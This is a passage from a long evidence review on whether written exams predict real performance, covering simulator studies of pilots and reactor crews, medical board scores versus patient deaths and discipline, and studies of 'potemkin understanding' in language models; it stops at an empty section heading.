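*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 20 airline pilots recovered from the same simulated stall twice, to isolate the effect of surprise. All the pilots first had a 20-minute briefing and practised recovering from eight upsets, four of them stalls. In one test flight, they knew that a stall would come when they passed a landmark. In the other, they believed that a new part of the experiment, about illusions of movement, had begun. Just before the landmark, the researchers asked them to rate how sick they felt on a scale displayed beside the throttles, and the stall began while they were looking away from the instruments. Half the pilots had the expected stall first and half had the surprise stall first.

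The researchers scored four parts of the recovery from the simulator's records.

| Part of the recovery | Pilots who did it, expected stall | Pilots who did it, surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pushed promptly, and for long enough to avoid further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
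| Used the trim to help keep the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

An examiner who watched only the expected stall would have seen 16 pilots begin the recovery correctly, but at least 10 of them did not do so when the stall surprised them. No pilot completed more parts of the recovery when surprised, and 14 completed fewer.

The same pilots flew both flights on the same day, so they knew about as much about stalls each time and would have scored nearly the same on a written exam before each flight. Landman and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of changing one's understanding of the situation. A pilot who expects a stall has done this work in advance, but one who expects an illusion has to give up that idea before the stall procedure comes to mind. One pilot described having a different "mental image" of the task and needing to switch.

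The consequences were milder than the table may suggest. Every pilot recovered within safe limits, and the average height lost rose only from 1,508 to 1,693 feet. The average response time rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, but some of the increase was probably time spent looking back at the instruments. The short practice had also left many pilots less than proficient, since half failed the third part of the recovery even when they expected the stall. Landman and colleagues acknowledge that better-trained pilots might be less affected by surprise.

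A real stall is more frightening than a simulated one. The pilots in this experiment did not report significantly more anxiety in the surprise flight, so we can learn little from it about how fear and surprise combine. David Woods, a researcher on human-machine systems quoted in Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World*, warns that pilots can respond very differently to simulated events than to comparable real ones.

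### Varied practice

Some of the same researchers then tested a remedy with 20 airline pilots in a simulator of a light twin-propeller airplane, a type that few of them flew regularly. All the pilots made 14 practice runs, with an engine failing in some and the rudder in others. Ten pilots knew which failure was coming and repeated the same version of it several times before moving on. For the other ten, the type of failure changed every two runs, the wind and the timing varied, and the instructor did not identify the failure until after the first run of each pair.

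The main test combined these failures in a way neither group had practised. The right engine lost most of its power during takeoff, the rudder later weakened, and the pilot had to fly a circuit and land. When one engine is much stronger than the other, the airplane tends to turn and roll towards the weak side. The pilot counters this with the rudder and the ailerons, the movable surfaces that roll the airplane, but both lose force as the airplane slows. Below about 80 knots, they are too weak to counter one engine at high power. A pilot who understands this will land faster than usual, or reduce the good engine's power and descend more steeply.

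Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Of the other eight, four landed elsewhere and four lost control. Three pilots with predictable practice reacted to losing control of the roll by adding power, which made the roll worse. At 80 knots, the pilots with varied practice averaged 19 percent of full throttle on the good engine, compared with 56 percent in the other group.

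Two further results suggest that the varied group had learned something about the airplane rather than becoming generally better at coping with surprises. Both groups took about the same time to identify the engine failure (22 and 21 seconds), so identifying it sooner does not explain the better landings. In a separate surprise, the airspeed indicator gradually began to read too low. Neither group had practised anything like this, and the groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they identified the problem.

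This is probably the best evidence in the pilot studies that a device model helps in an unrehearsed emergency. But the researchers inferred the pilots' understanding from their throttle settings and from how easy they said the events were to understand, and didn't ask them to explain why the airplane rolled. The pilots also gained any understanding they had by handling the airplane, as Bainbridge recommended, without extra lessons in theory. Each group had only ten pilots, the test came shortly after the practice, and the researchers had moved three experienced pilots into the predictable group to balance the two. Even so, the difference in landings is too large to attribute easily to chance.

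Training can also help pilots handle surprises without teaching them anything about the airplane. In an experiment for EASA, airline pilots learned a technique for managing their startle reaction. Those who used it after an unexpected event collected information better, and the training was short enough to fit into the limited time airlines have for it.

### Reactor crews beyond their procedures

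The pilots who stalled already had a procedure that fitted, but reactor crews in a study published by the NRC faced simulated accidents designed to make them work out part of the response for themselves. *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) analysed 38 runs of two accidents, using eleven crews at each of two plants. About half were working shift crews, and the rest were made up of licensed staff. All the crews had emergency procedures of the kind introduced after Three Mile Island. Because they knew that they would face a difficult emergency, the accidents tested how they coped with novelty more than how they coped with surprise.

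In the first accident, reactor coolant leaked into the residual heat removal system, which cools the reactor after a shutdown and is not built for the reactor's full pressure. A relief valve sent some of the radioactive water into a tank inside the containment building, and the tank burst. The instruments now seemed to show an ordinary leak inside containment, and the procedures directed the crews to treat it as one. Meanwhile, pressure built up in the low-pressure pipes. At the first plant, one of these pipes burst outside containment, and the crew could no longer isolate the leak. The procedure eventually instructed crews to identify and isolate the leak, but it did not explain how.

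At that plant, an alarm for high pressure in the residual heat removal system came on among many others around the time the reactor shut down. Five of the 11 crews noticed it and checked the system's gauges, and four of those five identified the problem early. Of the six crews that missed the alarm, four identified the problem only after a call from an instructor playing an operator in the building where the pipe had burst. Another worked it out by considering what could be filling the tank inside containment and then searching a printout of past alarms. The remaining crew never located the problem.

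Eight of the 11 crews eventually reached a single plausible explanation for the radiation inside and outside containment. Three of these eight had started with an implausible one, and each time a different crew member suggested the better explanation. This supports the NRC's decision to give crews an extra engineer. It also shows a limit of individual exams, since a crew can recover from one member's mistake.

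At the second plant, the leak spread further, through a heat exchanger into a separate cooling-water system. The plant had a procedure for leaks from the reactor into low-pressure systems, but crews could not always reach it by following the steps, and it did not cover the second leak. Most crews looked for the sources on their own, using diagrams and alarm printouts.

In the second accident, the steam generators lost their water supply. The procedure required the crews to open a relief valve on the pressuriser and then close it, but the valve kept leaking while its indicator showed it as closed, much as happened at Three Mile Island. The procedure included no guidance on this leak. The crews could have attributed the falling pressure to their own cooling of the reactor, but most recognised that the cooling could not account for everything they saw.

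The crews were less good at using discretion. At one plant, the procedure included a note that the crew might have to start the emergency water injection by hand if conditions got worse. Starting it would have countered the leak but could have delayed restoring water to the steam generators. Most crews did not realise that the choice was theirs, and the majority waited until conditions met a more explicit criterion. At the other plant, crews restored the water supply and returned to an earlier procedure, which included steps that would have cut it off again. Most crews noticed this and skipped those steps.

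These crews had to reason about how one system affects another, which requires a device model. Roth and colleagues observed this reasoning only through what people said and did on video. If nobody mentioned a gauge, the researchers assumed that nobody had noticed it. They did not test the operators' knowledge or compare the crews' exam marks. Two crews at the first plant came to believe that there were two separate leaks. Neither crew ever mentioned that the tank had burst, so they may have missed the one event that linked the symptoms, even if they knew how the pipes connect.

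All the crews were qualified to run the plant, but in every scenario at least one, or roughly one in ten, had trouble finding the source of the problem.

### Crisis checklists in the operating room

If people under pressure forget what they have learned, giving them written steps may work better than examining them. *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (Arriaga et al., 2013) tested this with 17 operating-room teams from three hospitals. The teams managed 106 crises, such as cardiac arrests and severe allergic reactions, in a simulated operating room. Each team had checklists for a randomly chosen half of its crises and worked from memory in the others. Every team did better with the checklists, and overall the teams missed 6 percent of the recommended life-saving steps with them and 23 percent without them.

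The trial counted the steps teams completed in simulations and did not measure whether real patients survived. Even so, the result weakens the case for exam questions that only require a candidate to recite the treatment for a rare crisis. Practising professionals working from memory left out almost a quarter of the steps they should have taken, and an inexpensive card on the wall can list those steps.

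A common reply is that a team has to recognise a crisis before it can choose the right card. Malignant hyperthermia, for example, is a rare and dangerous reaction to certain anaesthetic drugs. An early sign is a rise in the carbon dioxide the patient breathes out, which can also mean that the ventilator is delivering too little air. A team that blames the ventilator will not reach for the malignant hyperthermia card, however good the card is. Similarly, in the reactor study, the plant had a relevant written procedure, but the crews could not always get to it.

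Checklist designers can partly meet this objection by writing cards for symptoms as well as diagnoses. A team can turn to a card for low blood pressure or low oxygen based on the reading alone, and the card can then list possible causes. Symptom-based procedures in nuclear plants take the same approach. The team must still decide which cause fits the patient, and using the card takes time. A surgical team can have someone read it aloud while others treat the patient, but a pilot in a stall has only seconds to act.

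In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, an FAA-funded review, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue that advanced aircraft can now be in too many different states for anyone to write a checklist for each. They expect the remaining surprises to become rarer and more varied as automation improves, and want pilots to be able to solve problems flexibly. This supports examining how candidates recognise and reason about a crisis, and leaving the fixed steps to checklists, but it does not establish that a written exam can measure such flexibility.

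### Whether knowledge made the difference

Simulator studies can show that surprise makes trained people perform worse, and that pilots can prepare for it by practising in varied conditions. To find out whether people who do well on theory exams are less affected by surprise, researchers would also need to measure each person's knowledge beforehand and compare it with their performance in the simulator.

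Research from the 1980s came closer to this. Giffin, Rockwell and Smith (1984) had pilots diagnose system failures in simulated flights on a computer. They concluded that performance depended on the pilots' knowledge of the aircraft's subsystems, how they first organised the symptoms, and how efficiently they tested possible causes. This favours examining pilots on how the aircraft's systems work. But someone diagnosing a fault on a computer does not have to fly the aircraft at the same time, so knowledge may well matter more there than in the first seconds of a stall. *An investigation into pilot and system response to critical in-flight events* went further by combining knowledge tests with full mission simulations. It related pilots' characteristics to how they responded, although those characteristics include more than exam knowledge.

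Comparisons between kinds of pilot are harder to interpret. Flight Safety Foundation's *Managing the Unexpected* describes a Chinese study of 16 pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator. In the study, airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to unreliable airspeed, the fault that began the Air France accident. Test pilots generally study more aerodynamics than airline pilots. They also spend much of their working lives handling abnormal flight behavior, and employers select them for that work. Any of these differences could explain their faster reactions.

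The recent experiments were too small to show reliably whether exam marks predict performance, even if they had included the marks. To be statistically significant, a correlation between marks and performance has to reach about 0.44 with 20 pilots and about 0.60 with 11 crews, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of 0.3 would be useful to a licensing authority, but researchers would need about 85 pilots to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Each pilot can also be surprised only a few times before starting to expect it.

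## Whether exam scores predict later safety and patient outcomes

Medical boards can compare exam scores with later performance on a much larger scale than simulator researchers can. They hold the scores of thousands of doctors, and insurers and regulators keep records of what happens to those doctors and their patients. Comparing the scores with these records measures an exam's predictive validity, or how well its scores forecast performance on the job.

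Accidents in aviation and nuclear power are too rare for this method to work easily. Suppose, for illustration, that over ten years 1 in every 1,000 pilots with high marks had a serious accident, compared with 1.5 in every 1,000 with low marks. Researchers would need about 78,000 pilots in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. There are far fewer reactor operators than pilots, and serious reactor accidents are rarer still. Findings about doctors apply to these professions only by analogy, and the analogy is loose because most patients get worse over hours or days, and a doctor can usually ask a colleague or look something up.

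### Why studying only those who passed weakens correlations

A licensing authority needs to know how badly the candidates it rejects would have done the job, but those candidates aren't allowed to do it. Researchers can therefore usually compare exam scores with job performance only among people who passed. Because these people's scores vary less, other differences between them matter more, and the correlation between scores and performance is weaker than it would be among all candidates.

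*Construct-level predictive validity of educational attainment and intellectual aptitude tests* (McManus, Dewberry and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with A-levels, the exams British pupils take before university. If a medical school admitted only students with three A grades, all its students would have the same grades, so the grades could not correlate with anything. That would not show that applicants with three E grades would do just as well.

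The size of the effect depends on how many candidates fail. Let r be the correlation between marks and later performance among all candidates, and let u be the standard deviation of marks among those who pass, divided by the standard deviation among all candidates. The correlation among those who pass is then ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²). The table applies this formula to an exam with r = 0.40, assuming that marks follow a bell curve.

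| Share of candidates who pass | Correlation among those who pass |
|---|---|
| All | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.20 |

When most candidates pass an exam, the correlation between their scores and later results is only slightly weaker among those who passed than among everyone who took it. Selection for medical school weakens the correlation more because it excludes a much larger share of applicants. Across six British studies of medical students, McManus and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.17 between selection measures and later results, and estimated that it would have been 0.45 among all applicants. Their estimate also corrects for measurement error and for the many students who already had top grades, and it depends on assumptions about people who never entered medical school.

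Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, describe a further distortion that occurs when one strength can make up for another. An applicant with a poor test score gets in only by being good at something else. If that strength also improves later performance, the test looks less predictive than it is.

In medicine, researchers can partly avoid these problems by following some of the doctors who failed a board exam. Those doctors can often continue to practise, whereas a pilot who fails cannot fly passengers.

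### Exam marks and patients' deaths

Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, studied 6,898 hospitalists (doctors who look after patients during a hospital stay) who had recently finished training in the United States. The study covered 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. The median patient was 79, and 3.5 percent of patients died within seven days of admission.

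Patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter on the written certification exam of the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) had a seven-day death rate 8.0 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval, 3.1 to 13.0 percent) than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. At the average death rate, this is about three fewer deaths per 1,000 admissions.

Gray and colleagues compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for differences between patients, because a hospital that attracts high-scoring doctors may also have better nurses or healthier patients. According to Medical Xpress' *New analysis links resident physicians' exam scores to patient survival* (2024), even the bottom quarter of doctors had passing marks. If so, the marks contain useful information that is lost in a pass-or-fail certificate. But a difference in patient outcomes among doctors who passed does not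 show that the board set the pass mark correctly.

Patients of the top-scoring quarter of doctors were also 9.3 percent less likely to return to hospital within seven days. After 30 days, the difference in deaths had shrunk to 3.5 percent, and readmissions did not differ significantly. The average stay was only 3.6 days, so later outcomes probably depended more on other doctors and on care at home. High-scoring doctors consulted specialists slightly more often, and may have done better partly because they recognised when they needed help.

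Supervisors' ratings did not predict any of these outcomes. American training programmes rate residents on a national scale, called milestones, for skills such as patient care and professionalism. Patients of doctors with high overall ratings had a 2.7 percent higher seven-day death rate than patients of doctors with low ratings, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ratings of medical knowledge did not predict the outcomes either, although they are supposed to measure the same thing as the board's exam, according to ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024). Supervisors may be reluctant to mark down someone they work with, or programmes may use the scale differently. The contrast with the exam is also weaker than it appears, because the confidence interval for the overall ratings, which runs from 5.2 percent fewer deaths to 10.6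 percent more, slightly overlaps the interval for the exam.

The board later studied its Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment, which certified doctors can take instead of a long exam every ten years. They answer up to 30 questions every three months and can look things up. ABIM (2025) reports that among more than 4,000 hospitalists, the top quarter by score had an 8 percent lower seven-day death rate than the bottom quarter, or 4.1 fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. Memorised facts are less of an advantage in an open-book test, so this result suggests that the scores reflect more than recall. However, the hospital stays came from the two years before the doctors took part, so the result does not show that scores predict later outcomes. Some doctors may also have scored well because of what they had learned from those patients.

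Scores on general licensing exams have a similar link with patient deaths. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, analysed 150,907 patients treated by 1,744 doctors in Pennsylvania for heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic lung disease or strokes. An increase of one standard deviation in a doctor's average score was associated with 6 percent lower odds of death in hospital. Since 2.7 percent of the patients died, this is a difference of about 1.6 deaths per 1,000. Differences between doctors accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in the likelihood of death, and differences between hospitals for 12 percent. Norcini and colleagues had earlier found nearly the same link in the same set of records, so the two results are not independent evidence.

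*Journal Club* (2024), a post on the medical blog The Sheriff of Sodium, criticizes the earlier analysis mainly for crediting each patient's outcome to a single doctor, even though colleagues cover nights, specialists advise and intensive care doctors take over the sickest patients. Crediting the wrong doctor at random would tend to hide a real link rather than create a false one. The error is more serious if high-scoring doctors work in better teams. The post also notes that in the same model, patients of female doctors had 18 percent lower odds of death, a much larger difference than the one for exam scores. It takes this as a sign that the model missed other differences between doctors or their patients.

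### Written and oral exams

Researchers can use disciplinary records to compare oral exams with written ones. American anaesthesiology candidates must pass a written exam before taking the oral. Researchers, several of them from the board that runs both exams, followed 49,278 doctors who entered anaesthesiology training between 1971 and 2011. They recorded the first time a state medical board acted against each doctor's licence, for example by suspending or restricting it.

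They reported hazard ratios. A hazard is the rate at which an event happens, at a given time, among people who have not yet had it, and a hazard ratio is one group's hazard divided by another's. If 2 in every 1,000 doctors in one group face their first licence action each year, a hazard ratio of 3.5 means that 7 in every 1,000 do in the other group. If these rates stayed the same for 30 years, about 6 percent of the first group and 19 percent of the second would face an action.

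| Exam results | Hazard ratio for a licence action |
|---|---|
| Passed both exams on the first attempt | 1 (the comparison group) |
| Passed both, but needed more than one attempt at either or both | 1.19 to 1.59 |
| Passed only the written exam | 3.51 |
| Passed neither | 3.60 |

Doctors who had passed both the written and oral exams had a lower risk of licence actions than those who had passed neither exam. Those who had passed only the written exam had about the same risk as those who had passed neither.

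Licence actions are a poor measure of clinical understanding. The most common ground for losing a licence or having it restricted was substance use, which no anaesthesiology exam tries to detect. Leaving out those cases hardly changed the link with exam results, but that does not show what the oral exam detected, because a doctor who was already ill or in personal difficulty might fail the oral, or never return to take it, and later lose the licence for the same reason. Written exam results were also available only as pass or fail. A study of internists that used their actual marks found that higher written exam scores went with fewer licence actions.

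Among the anaesthesiologists, those whose supervisors had reported them as unsatisfactory at least once during training had about three times the hazard of a licence action, even after the researchers adjusted for exam results. Calling a trainee unsatisfactory is a rare and serious step, which may be why these reports were predictive when Gray's routine ratings were not. The two studies also measured very different outcomes.

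British results are more favourable to written exams. Wakeford, Ludka and colleagues (2018), in *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance*, linked the exam marks of family doctors and hospital physicians to sanctions by the General Medical Council, which range from a warning to removal from the register. Some of the exams were multiple-choice, and others were clinical exams in which candidates examined patients or talked to actors playing them. Both types predicted sanctions independently of each other, but the clinical exams predicted them significantly better.

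A doctor at the 2.5th percentile of marks was about 12 times as likely to face a sanction as one at the 97.5th. Those marks are almost four standard deviations apart, so the odds of a sanction were about 1.9 times as high for each standard deviation drop in marks. The risk kept falling as marks rose, even at the top of the range.

An exam that clearly predicts discipline may still be of little use for identifying which doctors will be disciplined. Reisdorff, Johnston and colleagues (2024) studied 34,871 emergency doctors in *Association between the American Board of Emergency Medicine Oral Certifying Examination*. Of those who failed the oral exam at least once, 2.3 percent later received severe disciplinary action, compared with 1.0 percent of those who passed on the first attempt. Nearly 98 percent of the doctors who had failed were therefore never severely disciplined. Because 93.5 percent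 of all the doctors had passed on the first attempt, that group still received roughly 330 of about 380 severe actions.

Oral exams may predict discipline because they partly test how well doctors communicate, and poor communication leads to complaints. In Vascular Specialist's *Study shows performance on the vascular qualifying examination does not predict performance*, the surgeon Libby Weaver reports that marks on the written vascular surgery exam did not predict who would pass the oral on the first attempt. Supervisors' ratings of knowledge and patient care predicted written results, while their ratings of communication predicted oral results. But examiners should not assume that a fluent candidate has a device model or its medical equivalent.

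### Surgeons' exams and operating skill

Surgeons who fail their board exams face more discipline later. Among 44,290 surgeons who first sought certification from the American Board of Surgery between 1976 and 2017, those who tried and failed to obtain it received 2.49 severe licence actions per 1,000 surgeons each year, compared with 0.77 for certified surgeons. The board's *General Surgery Recertification Exam Performance Associated With Subsequent Loss of License Actions* (2019) reports that certified surgeons who failed their first recertification exam also lost their licences more often.

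Certification is also associated with somewhat better surgical outcomes. One study covered 69,325 Medicare patients who had part of the colon removed by a surgeon in the first five years of practice. The adjusted 30-day death rate was 4.9 percent for patients of certified surgeons and 6.1 percent for patients of uncertified surgeons. Only 191 of the 4,430 surgeons were uncertified, and they may have differed from the certified surgeons in many ways besides their exam results.

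Xu, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Board certification, MOC, and surgical complications*, found that among 14,598 surgeons, those who were certified had 21 percent lower odds of being in the worst tenth for complications, but were not significantly more likely to be in the best tenth. This is roughly what a licensing exam should achieve, since its purpose is to keep out the weakest candidates. Outcomes were linked to the number of operations a surgeon performed, years in practice and hospital size, but had no measurable link to taking part in the boards' programme for maintaining certification.

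Vascular surgeons are an exception. Kraiss, Al-Dulaimi and colleagues (2020), in *Failure on a Vascular Surgery Board-American Board of Surgery Examination*, compared surgeons' exam results with deaths and major heart complications after operations on arteries. Physician's Weekly reports that exam performance had no correlation with these outcomes, whereas more years of experience were associated with much lower odds of complications and death. All of these surgeons held the board's certificate, so those who had failed an exam had since passed. The study therefore cannot show how surgeons who never passed would have done, but it is evidence against the idea that a first failure marks a surgeon as dangerous.

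Some of the largest differences in patient outcomes are between surgeons rated high and low on their operating skill. Birkmeyer and colleagues (2013) asked 20 surgeons in the United States to each submit one video of a typical keyhole operation to reduce the size of the stomach. At least ten other surgeons rated each video (*Supporting laparoscopic general surgery training with digital technology*). Among 10,343 patients, complications followed 5.2 percent of operations by the quarter of surgeons rated most skilled and 14.5 percent by the quarter rated least skilled, and death rates were 0.05 and 0.26 percent (*Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures*, a systematic review).

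This is a strong result for a performance check, especially because the surgeons chose their own videos. But each quarter contained only five surgeons, and their hospitals and patients may also have differed. The raters watched the same type of operation that the outcomes later came from, so the study provides little evidence about how the surgeons would handle an emergency they had not practised.

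Other research broadly supports the finding. The same review describes a study of 171 keyhole bowel operations in which assessors passed or failed each surgeon based on two videos. Complications followed 8.7 percent of operations by surgeons who passed and 25 percent by those who failed. *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy* reports that patients in Michigan who had part of a kidney removed bled less and had fewer readmissions when their surgeons were more skilled. *Evolution of the digital operating room* cites a 2020 study of 17 surgeons in which differences in skill accounted for more than a quarter of the variation in complication rates.

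Skill ratings do not always predict complications, however. In *Manual Video-Based Skill Assessment Does Not Predict Postoperative Outcomes*, Favazza, Rubinov and colleagues (2026) found no significant link between the two in 164 complex robotic operations on the stomach, liver, pancreas and nearby organs. Skill scores could range from 5 to 25, but they averaged 19.9 with a standard deviation of only 0.86, which left little difference in skill to compare with outcomes. The patients were also very ill, and more than half had complications.

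### Comparing the four kinds of assessment

The evidence covers patient outcomes well for some kinds of assessment and discipline better for others.

| Assessment | Patient outcomes | Discipline |
|---|---|---|
| Written exam | Higher marks went with fewer deaths (Gray and colleagues; Abulela and colleagues) | Higher marks went with fewer sanctions (Wakeford and colleagues); a pass in the written exam alone did not protect anaesthesiologists |
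| Oral exam | Little evidence separate from written exams | Failing went with more actions (Reisdorff and colleagues; anaesthesiologists) |
| Supervisors' ratings | No link (Gray and colleagues) | An unsatisfactory report went with more actions among anaesthesiologists |
| Observed performance | Higher skill usually went with fewer complications, but not in the study by Favazza and colleagues | British clinical exams predicted sanctions better than written ones |

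These results are not enough to rank the four assessments by how well they predict outcomes. The threefold difference in complications between Birkmeyer's surgeons is much larger than the 8 percent difference in deaths between Gray's hospitalists. But one doctor's work affects complications after an operation more directly than it affects whether a 79-year-old with several illnesses survives. To rank the assessments fairly, researchers would need to apply all four to the same doctors and follow the same outcomes. Gray and colleagues compared two of them this way, and the written exam predicted outcomes better.

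The results weaken the claim that written exams measure only skill at passing exams. But they do not support replacing performance checks with written exams, since watching people work predicts how well they do the same work.

### Who did the studies, and what the marks measure

Exam boards produced much of this evidence about their own exams. Gray works for ABIM, several of the anaesthesiology researchers worked for that specialty's board, and Abulela and colleagues did their study within the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the licensing exam. These ties don't mean the results are wrong, and Gray's co-authors included researchers from Harvard. But analysts make many choices, such as which patients to leave out and what to adjust for. The Sheriff of Sodium describes an experiment in which 29 teams analysed the same data on football referees and got 29 different results.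 Outsiders cannot easily try other choices with the licensing data because the boards control access to the marks.

General ability may also explain part of the link, as it may have in the lumbar puncture experiment, because intelligent, conscientious people may both score well and look after patients well. People who do well on one medical exam tend to do well on others. *Analysis of Surgeon and Program Characteristics Associated with Success* (2025), for example, reports that licensing exam scores strongly predict success on the surgical board's exams. High scores also help new doctors get into better training programmes, which may account for some of the later difference. Comparing doctors within the same hospital, as Gray did, does not remove this advantage.

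Reasoning ability is probably not the whole explanation. McManus and colleagues estimated that first-year medical school exam results had a corrected correlation of 0.81 with A-level grades but only 0.25 with an aptitude test meant to measure reasoning. What students had learned, or the habits that helped them learn it, predicted exam results better than reasoning did. But the outcome was another exam, and A-level grades also reflect motivation. Wakeford and colleagues suggest that similar psychological processes may underlie both studying medicine successfully and behaving well as a doctor.

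The reason exam scores predict patient outcomes matters more for training doctors than for selecting them. If scores predict outcomes because diligent people earn higher marks, teaching more theory may not improve those outcomes.

Gray and colleagues used total marks, so their result does not distinguish questions that require recall from questions that require conceptual understanding. A board could score the two kinds separately and compare each score with deaths. If the recall questions predicted deaths as well as the conceptual ones did, the case for testing understanding would be weaker.

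### Routine patients and emergencies

Most of these outcomes come from ordinary work. A heart attack is an emergency for the patient, but hospitals treat heart attacks every day and have procedures for them. Doctors with high exam scores could have fewer patient deaths because they make fewer everyday mistakes, and still be no better than other doctors when no procedure fits.

The nearest measure of how well staff handle an emergency is failure to rescue, the share of patients with complications who die. It roughly separates how well staff respond from how often things go wrong. Silber and colleagues used it to study nearly 145,000 elderly patients who had surgery in Pennsylvania between 1991 and 1994. They compared the 8,894 patients whose mid-career anaesthesiologists had no board certificate with the rest. Patients of the uncertified doctors had 13 percent higher odds of dying. Their odds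 of dying after a complication were also 13 percent higher, which corresponds to about nine more deaths for every 1,000 patients with complications.

The finding fits the view that certified doctors respond better when a patient suddenly deteriorates. However, certification requires a written exam, an oral exam and completed training, so we cannot attribute the difference to any one of them. Also, most surgical complications, such as bleeding or pneumonia, are familiar problems and not novel emergencies.

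The uncertified anaesthesiologists also tended to work in hospitals with fewer nurses per bed and fewer certified surgeons, which may explain some of the deaths. Rescuing a patient depends heavily on whether a nurse notices the problem and an intensive care bed is free. Schwappach, Zwahlen and Havranek (2026), in *Between-Hospital Variation in Failure to Rescue After Major Surgery*, found that the odds of death after a complication differed by a factor of 3.1 between the best and worst Swiss hospitals, after adjusting for how ill the patients were. When hospitals differ that much, a 13 percent difference between groups of doctors could easily come from where they work.

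## Whether exam answers show understanding in an AI system

The doctors whose exam marks predicted their patients' survival had all been through medical school and years of supervised work. An AI agent can earn the same marks without either. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions to complete a task, with little or no human approval of each step. Most agents run on a large language model, a program that learns to predict text from an enormous amount of writing and then gets further training in following instructions and solving problems.

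Language models now pass many professional exams easily. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (February 2026) reports that four models from 2025 (GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each scored above 95 percent on Japan's national medical licensing exam. Some critics think such exams emphasise the wrong thing. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes Narayanan and Kapoor: "It's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day."

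Answering questions isn't a pilot's or a surgeon's job, but examiners can rely on exams because people who answer a sample of questions correctly rarely misunderstand the rest of the subject badly. People with high marks also tend to have other useful qualities that the exam does not test, such as diligence. Neither pattern has to hold for an AI system.

A short exam works because people's mistakes follow patterns. A student pilot who believes that a wing stalls only below a fixed speed will go wrong on steep turns, dive recoveries and flying with a heavy load, so a question about any one of these can expose the mistake. A language model might get the steep turn right and the dive wrong, then get the dive right when someone rewords the question, so an examiner who asked only about steep turns would learn little about the rest.

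### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) defines this concern formally. It treats an interpretation of a concept as a function, f, that sorts examples into valid and invalid ones. One interpretation, f*, is correct, and people hold only a limited number of wrong ones. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only by holding f*. An AI system has potemkin understanding if it answers every question in a keystone correctly but sorts some other example differently from f*. The term comes from Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

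An exam written for people is therefore a valid test of a language model if the model can misunderstand a concept only in the ways people do. There is some direct evidence that models' mistakes differ from people's. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills compared humans and GPT-5 on errors such as judging that two things together are more likely than one of them alone, and found different patterns.

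Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and the models got 94.2 percent of the definitions right. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly.

| Task | Example | Wrong answers after a correct definition |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | 28% (guessing would give 50%) |
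| Generate | Construct a game in which a given player has a strictly dominant strategy | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku with a missing section | 40% |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to rhyme when completing a poem in that scheme, and then recognised that its words did not rhyme.

The researchers also tested whether the models had merely learned a wrong definition and applied it consistently. They had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judge what it had produced. On average the models contradicted themselves about 11 percent of the time. GPT-4o did so in 32 percent of cases, while o3-mini, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, did so in fewer than 2 percent. DeepSeek-R1 also rarely contradicted itself but got about half of the editing tasks wrong, so consistency did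 not guarantee correct use.

When the researchers required a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept, its performance on further examples was only modestly better than when they required the definition alone. This suggests that a certifier probably couldn't fix the problem with a longer exam of the same kind.

The main objection, made in the LessWrong post *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, is that people also memorise definitions they cannot use, and that Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how often. The post's author suspected that people would still do better than the models. Experiments on people support the objection, since many of the students whom Kulasegaram and colleagues taught physiology remembered principles that they could not apply well to new cases. Human exams therefore don't contain perfect keystones, meaning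 questions that people can answer correctly only if they understand the concept. The remaining question is how much larger the gap between remembering a concept and applying it is in AI systems. Mancoridis and colleagues cannot answer it because they did not give their tasks to people.

Their seven models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the error rates do not describe current systems, but newer work has found related failures. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) gave models technical definitions that the researchers had falsified, and every model accepted 69 of them. In 78 other cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model rejected. One of these definitions described a standby component that takes over after a failure, but left out that the primary component must be the one that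 fails. The paper suggests that models with broad knowledge fill in the missing words without treating the gap as an error. Human experts can misread a text in the same way, but an examiner would not normally expect the stronger candidates to miss an error that a weaker one catches.

### Changing the exam questions

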